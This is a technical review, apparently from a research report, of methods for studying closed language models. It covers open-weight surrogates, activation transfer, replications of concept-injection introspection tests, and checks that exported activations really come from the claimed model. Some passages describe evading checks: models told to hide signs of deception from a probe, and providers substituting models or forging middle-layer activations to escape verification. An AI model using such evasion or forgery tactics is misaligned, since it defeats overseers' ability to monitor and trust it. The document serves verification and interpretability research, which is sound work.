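The attention result seems like a reason to be cautious about surrogates. Attention weights determine how much each position draws from earlier ones, and the open models distributed them over the prompt in almost the same way. Yet one model's attention to a sentence explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because the measurement that requires the weights is less informative about the other model than deleting text is.

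The 0.2% figure overstates the problem, though, because attention weights are never negative and so cannot show whether a sentence pushes towards "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored the direction of each attribution and looked only at its size, average attention explained about 20% of the variation, or 14% on passage sentences.

They also split attributions into two factors. If removing a sentence changes the final state by Δz, and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

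attribution = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

Here ‖Δz‖ is how far the state moves, and the cosine is how closely the movement lines up with the answer. Between open models, r² was 0.843 for the distance and 0.201 for the cosine. Much of the agreement on distance arose because deleting the instructions moves every model's state a long way. On passage sentences, r² was 0.599 for the distance and 0.137 for the cosine. Even so, the distance in a surrogate explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on those sentences, much more than attention did. An internal measurement can carry over to another model, but B has to test the one it plans to use.

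Agreement at the output is also weak evidence of agreement in the middle layers. For the five open models, the researchers applied the final readout to each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. Attribution fidelity stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers and reached 0.40 only at the end. A version of the lens trained for each layer gave similar curves in a small check, which suggests that the low values aren't just a result of the lens reading early layers badly. If A's claim concerns a middle layer, B can't assume that a surrogate with matching outputs also matches there.

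### Qwen as a stand-in for GPT-4o

An average over a benchmark hides large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell, from the surrogate alone, which questions it could be trusted on. They used a measure they call support, which is the most that any one sentence in the passage pushes the model towards its own answer. High support means the answer depends heavily on one sentence.

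When BoolQ questions were ranked by support in Qwen 2.5-14B, Qwen's most influential passage sentence was the same as GPT-4o's for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, guessing would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time, so part of Qwen's success didn't require a language model.

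The result held for the other five hosted models (76% to 86% matches in the top third) and when Llama 3.1-8B was the surrogate (70% to 84%). Qwen matched the hosted models about as often as they matched one another. When the researchers ranked questions by Qwen's confidence, measured by the size of its log-odds, instead of by support, the top third had slightly fewer matches than the rest (medians of 57% and 61%). Log-odds can be large even when the answer doesn't depend on any single sentence.

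Support works less well for the questions an auditor may care about most. The surrogate answered "true" to more than four-fifths of the high-support questions. Passages usually state a true answer in one sentence, while a false answer often follows from something the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't detect an omission. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the match in the top third was only 40% to 49%, so Qwen couldn't explain another model's mistakes unless it made the same ones.

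### The case for convergence

Open-weight stand-ins would need less checking if capable models all developed similar internal states. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that the states are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Another is that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one.

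"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, it took the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and calculated the share of pairs on both lists. This mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't require the two models to use the same coordinates. The score rose as the language models got better at predicting text.

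In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked how much of the trend could be chance. They shuffled the pairing between images and captions, recomputed each score, and counted only the excess over the shuffled scores. Wider models get higher scores by chance on measures such as CKA. Deeper models do too, because they offer more pairs of layers and researchers usually report the best pair. After the correction, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models' representations become more alike in which items are close to one another, but not in the distances between them.

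Even that agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models can give an item the same nearest neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the ten-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew.

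Researchers disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) report that it persists if the captions are clean and informative. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

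Some critics object to the interpretation instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the idea that they reflect an underlying Platonic truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that covariance-based measures cannot determine what a representation is about, so researchers who use them risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared representation.

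Most of this dispute is about images and text, but B wants to compare two language models, which is an easier case. *SharedSAE* (2026) built a single dictionary of features that could describe an activation in any of four language models as a combination of its entries. Features computed from one model explained on average 73% of the variance in another model's activations, compared with 61% for a direct linear map. The four models evidently share a good deal, but fitting either the dictionary or the map requires activations from every model, and B has none from A's model unless A exports them.

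### Moving activations between models

If two models shared internal states, a researcher might expect to translate an activation from one and use it in the other. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with two small models from the same family, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a linear map from a layer two-thirds of the way through the smaller model to the corresponding layer of the larger one. The translated vectors matched the larger model's own activations with a cosine of about 0.97 and an R² of about 0.88, after scaling all activations to the same length.

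They then inserted the translations while the larger model answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning. The score is the share of replies containing the correct answer.

| What they inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| The model's own activations | 8.8% |
| The translation, added at 1% strength | 9.3% |
| The translation, replacing the original | 0.3% |
| The translation, scaled to the normal length, replacing the original | 0.8% |
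| Translations from other questions, replacing the original | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the normal length, replacing the original | 0.0% |

Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, so the insertion method worked. Adding the translation produced a gain indistinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising for such a small change. Replacing the activations with the translation nearly eliminated the model's ability to answer, even after Zhang and Xin corrected its length. A translation from the right question did hardly any better than one from the wrong question.

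The lack of improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the larger model already had the full question and answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and the smaller model may have had no useful information to add. The damage from replacement is stronger evidence that a vector can be very close to the original by a standard measure and still be unusable. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, task, layer and type of map. They suggest training the map for its effect on the receiving model instead of for how closely its vectors match the originals.

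A cosine of 0.97 may also be weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found cosines of almost 1 between the averaged activations of random pairs of words, because one early token dominated every average. B should therefore compare any cosine with the value for mismatched texts. Other similarity measures can also be misleading. In the same study, CKA between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01 after training but 0.8 when both had random weights.

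Cárdenas Piepereit fixed the criteria for success in advance and trained a small network to translate activations from one model to another in three pairs of models. The translated activations were enough to pick out the right question among 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translation into the second model while it wrote a reply to an almost empty prompt, and checked whether the reply resembled the original question. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, compared with none when the translation came from an unrelated question. It never worked in the two pairs where Mistral-7B received the activations. The one positive result is fragile, because the corrected p-value was 0.047 and the 30 trials covered only ten questions.

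*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites both studies to support a distinction between activations that line up geometrically and activations that another model can use. For B, this means a probe direction or an edit found in a surrogate is unlikely to work unchanged in A's model, even if similarity scores are high. A's more general claim is less affected, because two models could both settle on an answer early but record it along unrelated directions. A failed transfer of activations is therefore not evidence that A is wrong.

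### Choosing and checking a surrogate

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's fidelity at the level of the explanation a researcher wants to give.

1. **Screen several open models on prediction fidelity.** B should use questions from A's own tasks and calculate r² separately for each correct answer. Instruction-tuned models are the better candidates, because untuned Qwen models of every size gave log-odds near zero whatever the correct answer was. The smallest tuned model, with half a billion weights, was a poor match for all the others. Choosing a surrogate from the same family as the closed model helped only slightly on BoolQ and not at all on WinoGrande.

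2. **Measure attribution fidelity with a change that suits the claim.** A's claim is about written reasoning, so B should give both models the same transcript and remove sentences of the reasoning. It can't rely on a score from another kind of change. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 on ANLI, but when the researchers reworded the system prompt, the resulting shifts in log-odds had an r² of only 0.095.

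3. **Find the floor and the ceiling.** B can shuffle attributions among sentences with the same role for the floor and repeat the closed model's runs for the ceiling. It should leave out any case where the service doesn't return a log-probability for one of the answers, and report how many it left out. When the researchers filled such gaps with a very low value instead, median attribution fidelity between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165.

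4. **Run the internal experiment on at least two surrogates.** If it gives different results in two open models that both pass the earlier checks, B has no basis for saying which one A's model resembles.

5. **Turn the internal result into a prediction about the closed model.** Suppose the surrogate's activations settle just after the sentence that states a subtotal. B can then predict that forced answers from A's model will keep changing if B cuts the transcript before that sentence, and will hold steady if B cuts it afterwards. B should write this prediction down before querying A's model, and test it on transcripts that it didn't use to choose the surrogate.

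6. **Repeat the checks if the closed model may have changed.** Gemini gave identical results in five consecutive runs, but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier.

If the prediction in step 5 comes true, B has evidence that A's model responds to changed inputs as the surrogate does, but B hasn't observed anything inside A's model. The fidelity study didn't test whether probes, activation patching or steering carry over, and it says that deleting sentences may be the wrong test for claims about specific circuits.

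All four benchmarks are also classification tasks, in which the models answered immediately with one of a few labels. Open-ended writing would need a different scoring method, and nobody has shown that these fidelity figures apply to models that reason at length before answering.

The study included no model that withholds log-probabilities. B could estimate them by sampling, but an attribution is the difference between two estimates and includes the errors in both. To estimate an attribution with a standard error of 0.2, B would need about 200 samples from each version of the prompt if "true" and "false" were equally likely, and about 5,000 if one of them had a probability of 1%. Some of GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ were above 30 in magnitude, which puts the probability of the less likely answer below one in ten trillion. On such questions, B would see the same answer every time, with or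 without the sentence, and could not measure an attribution.

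## How Anthropic's introspection experiments fared on other companies' models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude can sometimes detect a change that researchers make to its activations and name the concept behind it. Outsiders could test this claim only on other models. Several groups have since repeated the work on open models, with results that range from no detection to detection in half of the coherent replies.

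### The original experiments

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words. He recorded the residual stream just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Concept injection means adding this vector to the stream at one layer while the model processes a different text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, v is the concept's vector and α is the strength of the injection.

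The researchers told Claude that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes and then named the right word. It failed if it mentioned the word before claiming a detection, because Claude could have inferred the injection from its own text.

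Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the layers and had a strength of 2, and less often at other layers. Lindsey ran 50 trials per setting, so the 95% confidence interval for a 20% rate is 11% to 33%. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also inflates the rate somewhat. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

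Lindsey also ran several controls. Injections did not make Claude more likely to answer yes to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Random vectors produced a detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Claude might have answered yes only to get a chance to talk about the word, so in another version he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. But when he did not explain injections and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

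Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. It must be accurate, depend causally on the internal state it describes, not be inferred from the model's own output, and come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state. He says the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth.

Repeating this on Claude requires writing to its activations, which neither log-probabilities nor exported activations allow.

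### Opposite results from one Llama model

An independent researcher tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model with public weights, using two concepts that had worked on Claude: love and text in capitals. None of 400 replies met Lindsey's criteria, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. Weak injections left the replies coherent but had no visible effect. With strong injections, the model named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search of the strengths in between found none that worked.

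Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts and got a positive result. At the best layer, the model claimed to detect an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The first researcher used layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that had worked on Claude, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through. At layer 80, the model named the concept correctly in only 0.7% of their trials, and at that rate 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. Other possible explanations are the first researcher's compressed 8-bit version of the model, the small number of concepts and differences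 in the injection code. The researcher tentatively concluded that Anthropic's training methods were responsible for Claude's success, but a search at the wrong depth can't support that conclusion.

The two positive rates, 20% for Claude and 31.7% for Llama, are not comparable either. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald excluded them. If 30 of 100 replies are coherent and 9 of those claim a detection, the rate is 9% by the first method and 30% by the second. Lederman and Mahowald accepted settings where as few as 5% of replies were coherent. They also kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25% in some layer, which raises the average.

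### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words related to the injected concept. The model claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at its best layer, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." If the model had some access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

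Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 or later, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Naming therefore depends partly on the injection continuing to push the reply towards the word. Lindsey's rule about word order doesn't exclude this, since a model could detect something unusual, answer yes, and then name the concept only because the injection is still active.

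Detection also depended on the question. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where this happened less, but even at one of those, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. In 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so a bias toward yes does not explain all of the effect. Plain factual questions like Lindsey's had shown little of this bias because they don't resemble the experiment, so a repeat on Claude should include questions that do.

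### The effect of training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Lindsey advised on the work, so it is not fully independent. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After post-training, it gave no false alarms and detected some injections.

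OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from several training stages, which made it possible to locate the change. After training on example answers, the model still gave many false alarms. These fell to almost zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Macar and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the model did worse than chance.

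Post-training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They traced detection to features that respond to the injection and suppress the features that otherwise produce a default "no".

They also tested whether injections simply push the model in a "yes" direction. If so, a vector and its exact opposite could not both cause detection. Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concepts' vectors caused detection whether it was added or subtracted. A general push towards "yes" may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

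These results make it hard to apply successes or failures on open models to Claude. An open model could fail because its training suppresses reports that Claude's training allows. Outsiders also can't compare the stages of Claude's training as Macar and colleagues did with OLMo.

### Measuring probabilities instead of replies

When asked whether a concept has been injected, a model may almost always answer "no" even though the injection has made "yes" more likely. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, therefore measured the probability of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking the question. Because the text of that exchange was fixed and the injection had ended, the model could detect the injection only from what remained in the stored results for the earlier tokens.

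With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. An outsider counting replies would need about 39,000 per group to detect a difference this small. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a transformer could draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

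They tried 24 prompts. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from near chance to 84% in the full comparison. The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A null result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence, even about the model tested.

Changes in probability can also mislead, because the same shift in log-odds changes some probabilities much more than others. Log-odds of −8 and −3 correspond to probabilities of 0.03% and 4.7%. If an injection adds 3 to both, the first probability stays below 1%, but the second rises to 50%. If the first is for a factual question and the second is for the question about injected thoughts, the effect looks specific to introspection when it isn't. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found this error. A strong injection at the first layer gave 97.3% detection accuracy, but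 it shifted answers to unrelated questions towards "yes" by the same amount.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the comparison to 14 open models. Its author measured how far injections moved the log-odds of "yes" on the introspection question, and subtracted the movement on factual questions. The average difference was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163. The author argues that injections make the model less certain, which weakens any strong preference. Models start with a strong preference for "no" on the introspection question, so "yes" becomes more likely.

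Models vary widely around this average, from −2.83 for Qwen-32B to +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B. The explanation is also limited, because a shift towards zero can never make "yes" more likely than "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 84% accuracy requires "yes" to have a probability of at least 68% after an injection. However, they got that figure by asking whether any concept seemed particularly salient, and they concede that a model could answer from the concept's direct effect, without monitoring its own state. Lederman and Mahowald's two large models also don't fit the explanation well, since injections made "yes" less likely on their factual questions.

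In a second test, the post's author injected one concept and asked about another. No model reliably distinguished matching from mismatched concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replied in the comments that the author had left the injection on while the model answered. With the injection off, their model could often pick the right concept from a shuffled list of nine, although it never picked cats or bread. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that this shows only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection.

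### A prompt that imitates an injection

In Lindsey's design, an injected state is always unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third condition to distinguish this from detecting an injected state. They did not change the activations, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

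When the only possible answers were that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. But they also reported many of the prompt manipulations as injected thoughts. This might seem fair when they had no way to report a manipulated prompt, so Singh and colleagues added that as a third answer. Llama then scored near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the test with two answers and failed it with three.

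In a related earlier experiment, Lindsey injected a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Claude could often repeat the sentence when asked to, and name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about, so the injection did not simply replace the text. But the experiment did not require Claude to decide whether an odd state came from the text or from an injection, which the open models failed to do.

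Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models introspect, because a system could monitor the content of its internal states without knowing where they came from. They also say that passing the three-way test would not be enough to show introspection, since a model might pass by simply reporting an intervention whenever its activations exceed a certain size. They want evidence of a separate internal process that represents the model's own states, and cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step.

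Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in the earlier tests, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later found that its accuracy rose from 55% to between 79% and 94% when they added any one of five documents to the prompt, even one about gardening. The two groups disagree less on the main point. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that the model monitors its own states, and they say they haven't tested whether it can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

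### Thinking about a word on request

Lindsey's last experiment required only reading activations. He asked models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the word's vector. In every Claude model he tested, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word.

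A 2026 replication found the same difference in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging in size from 270 million to 235 billion weights. The difference showed no clear trend with size, and stronger wordings did not increase it.

For Gemma, the result depended on how the researchers processed the activations. A few dimensions of these activations have far larger values than the rest and dominate the cosine. In an invented example, the word's vector is (0, 1, 0) and the average state without any instruction about a word is (100, 0, 0).

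| Instruction | State | Cosine with the word | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | (100, 2, 1) | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Don't think about it | (100, 1, 2) | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Centring means subtracting the average state first. Without it, the difference is 0.01, and a small error in the first entry of the word's vector could hide it. The replicators' Gemma results were very noisy until they centred the activations, so an outsider who skipped this step might have reported a failure. They calculated the average from prompts that didn't name a word to think about, so the correction could not have introduced the effect.

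This part of Anthropic's work replicates well, but it is weak evidence of introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that models with a billion weights cannot detect injections without special training, yet even smaller models show the effect of the instruction. The replicators suspect that the instruction simply marks the word as worth attending to, as Lindsey had also suggested. They also found no sign that models could use this control to avoid monitoring. When they told two Qwen models to suppress signs of deception, a probe for deception worked as well as before.

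### What the repeats imply for Claude

The verdict differs for each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Result on open models | Access needed to test it on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports injections more often than it gives false alarms | Replicated in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, but only with suitable prompts and layers | Writing to activations |
| It names the injected concept | Partly replicated, at low rates and with help from the continuing injection | Writing to activations |
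| It distinguishes an injection from other unusual input (Lindsey did not claim this) | Not found in the models that Singh and colleagues tested | Writing to activations |
| Telling it to think about a word strengthens the word in its activations | Replicated in all 14 models | Exported activations |

The successes show that the basic effect doesn't require anything unique to Claude. Neither the successes nor the failures establish whether Claude's 20% success rate is accurate, because results depend on post-training and on how a model reacts to particular prompts, which differ even between open models. Claude might be able to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts where Llama could not, or it might, like Llama, be responding to anything unusual.

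An experiment on Anthropic's servers could narrow this down with 440 short replies. Anthropic would first fix the layer and the strength. An outsider would then choose 88 new words, so that Anthropic could not tune the settings to them, and assign each word to every condition in a random order. Anthropic would return the replies for the outsider to grade.

The test would use two groups of 88 replies to Lindsey's original prompt, one with injections and one without. If at least 15 injections succeeded by his criteria, the 95% interval for the success rate would be entirely above 10%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach 15 successes about four times in five. The outsider should also set a limit on false alarms in advance, such as one among the 88 replies without injections.

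In the other three groups, Claude would answer Singh and colleagues' three-way question after an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither. The outsider would compare how often Claude reported altered activations after an injection and after a manipulated prompt. With 88 replies in each group, the experiment could distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 5%. For the same injections, Anthropic should also return the log-odds of "yes" on the original question and on unrelated questions, including some that resemble the experiment. The log-odds would show, without further replies, whether the injections had shifted every answer.

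If Claude passed the first test and failed the second, it would be in the same position as Llama-3.1-70B. If it passed both, generic detection of unusual input would be a much less likely explanation, although Lindsey's fourth requirement would remain unproven. In either case, the outsider would have to trust that Anthropic had run the right model and made the injections as specified.

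## Making sure the data come from the model under test

Laboratory B can use the replies, log-probabilities or activations it receives from Laboratory A to study A's model only if that model produced them. The data may come from a different model without anyone cheating, because a company may update its model between the two laboratories' experiments or serve a compressed copy. A company could also substitute another model on purpose or invent some of the numbers. B can often detect accidental mismatches from outputs, but fraud is much harder to detect, particularly when the data come from a middle layer.

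### How a model changes under the same name

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that experiments on closed models support fewer conclusions than researchers tend to draw. One reason is that the models change over time. OpenAI regularly changes ChatGPT and has not always announced it. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

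Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can also change a model's behaviour. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values. If they run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Providers rarely disclose whether they quantise their models, or what hardware and software they use.

A second difficulty is that a commercial service may filter the model's replies or pass arithmetic to a calculator, as well as add a hidden prompt. If the service sends A's sums to a calculator before the model writes its reasoning, the answer will look settled very early, and B will learn nothing about how the model does arithmetic.

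Even when the model and settings haven't changed, B can get slightly different log-probabilities at busy and quiet times, because rounding depends on the batch size, which varies with server load. Michaelov and colleagues note that even commercial APIs that let users control the sampling don't offer fully deterministic generation.

These numerical differences are usually small, but not always. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) studied neural networks that predict the state of electricity grids. One type takes eigenvectors of the grid's network as input. When Peng and Nair computed these on a different kind of processor and changed nothing else, the average error of the same trained networks rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, and the programs on the two processors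 did not always return the same one. Language models don't normally take inputs like this, so B shouldn't expect rounding alone to have such an effect. But a different tokenizer or chat template could, because it also changes the network's input.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, or for generating solutions that researchers can check by other means. They conclude that evaluating a closed model or comparing it with others is possible only in principle, and that studying its internal mechanisms is not possible at all. If A claims that its model has settled on an answer early at least once, a genuine example remains valid after the model is updated. But A needs a stable version to claim that this happens in 90% of transcripts, because that is also a prediction about the next hundred.

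Their verdict on mechanisms is too strong for B's situation. They define a closed model as one that returns only text, so the verdict doesn't cover exported activations or experiments on the developer's machines. For evaluation, they would accept a provider that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available for a reasonable period, and gives assurances that it does both, but they know of none that meets all three conditions.

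B can reduce the damage by running all its conditions side by side. Suppose B tests early hints on Monday and late hints on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday. B can't separate the effect of the update from that of the hint's timing. If B mixes the two kinds of trial in random order, an update affects both equally. B should also record the version name, date and settings of every query. As Michaelov and colleagues point out, readers can then at least see when they should not assume that the result still holds.

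### Detecting a change from outputs

To find out whether a model has changed, B can send the same prompts on two occasions and run a two-sample test. The test estimates how likely B would be to see such different batches of outputs if one model had produced both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this idea to commercial services in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

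MMD² = similarity within batch 1 + similarity within batch 2 − 2 × similarity between the batches

Each similarity is an average over pairs of texts. It might be the share of positions at which two texts have the same character.

For one-word replies, similarity is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model says "yes" in 30 of 40 replies in March and 10 of 40 in June. The average similarity is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 within each batch and 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 between them, so MMD² is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5. B then pools the 80 replies and repeatedly splits them at random into two batches of 40, recalculating MMD² each time. Fewer than one split in 10,000 gives a value of 0.5 or more, so the model has almost certainly changed. With 3 of 4 "yes" replies in March and 1 of 4 in June, MMD² is also 0.5, but about half of all random splits give a value at least that large.

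Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77% against a range of changes, including quantisation, with an average of ten samples per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released.

Meta's weights provided a reference for telling which services were wrong. For a closed model, B has only outputs from an earlier date to compare against, so B can show that the model has changed, but not that it was the right model to begin with. A's own saved outputs are a better reference. If A saved enough of them, B can test whether the public service still matches the model A measured, though B has to trust that the outputs are genuine.

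Log-probabilities make the test far cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared the average log-probabilities of a single output token. They report that this can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Suppose an update raises a token's log-probability by 0.01, and server noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, B needs

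n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 / 0.01)² ≈ 63

queries on each occasion. If B sees only text and the token has a probability of 50%, the same update raises its frequency by half a percentage point. To detect that by counting, B needs about 157,000 queries on each occasion.

A test this sensitive will also detect differences that don't matter. If B collects all its reference data at night, the test may detect a change every morning, so the reference data should cover the same range of hours as the later queries. A daily test at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. When the test finds nothing, B can't conclude that the model is the same unless the sample was large enough to detect a change that would matter to A's claim.

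These checks work poorly against a provider that is trying to avoid detection. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model on only 10% of requests, every difference in output rates shrinks to a tenth, and B needs about a hundred times as many samples to detect it. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the original model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both tactics and concludes that tests on text alone are weak against them. B's best defence is to test with the same kind of prompts it uses in its experiment.

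### Matching exported activations to outputs

If A gives B a file of activations, B can check the final layer against the public service. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final state by a fixed matrix, so a single matrix must convert every final state in the file into the logits the service returns for the same input.

In the earlier toy model, the states for prompts 1 and 2 were (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the logits of "no" were 1 and 0. The only row that fits both is (0, 1). If A's file gives (2, 1) as the state for prompt 3, B predicts a "no" logit of 1, which is what the service returns. If the file gives (2, 3), B predicts 3 and knows that something is wrong.

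Testing a real model takes many more texts. As with probes, the matrix can fit too few states perfectly even if they come from the wrong model, so B should fit it on more positions than the state has dimensions and then use it to predict the logits at new positions. B also has to collect the logits itself, by sending A's transcripts to the public service, because states and logits that both came from A could agree perfectly and still come from the wrong model.

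This is a strong check when B can get full logits. If A also discloses W, and its columns are independent, only one final state fits each list of logits, so a file that passes contains the true states up to rounding error. The check can't verify a vector's length before normalisation, because that length can't be recovered from the logits.

Most services that return log-probabilities return only a few. With 20 at each position, even if B knew W, it would have only 19 differences to constrain the state's 4,096 dimensions, leaving 4,077 unchecked. A forger could alter the state along A's probe direction without changing any number B can see, as long as that direction lies within the unchecked dimensions.

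States from earlier layers are harder to check, because B needs the weights to run the non-linear steps between those layers and the output. A could supply genuine final states and invented states for layer 16, and B could not detect the invented ones from the model's outputs.

B can still catch careless forgeries. Attention never uses later tokens, so two texts with the same first 50 tokens must have almost identical states at those tokens, at every layer. B can ask A to record several such pairs. Numbers that A invented separately for each text would fail this test, but activations from another model would pass, because its attention has the same restriction. B could also check whether the middle-layer states predict the final ones. This is weak evidence too, since linear maps between different models' activations fit fairly well.

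### What an activation fingerprint proves

Somebody who has the weights can check activations recorded from a middle layer by running the same text again, but exact comparison is impractical because activations change slightly with the batch size. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, is nearly useless for this check because changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. Hashes are ideal for checking the weights, since those stay fixed.

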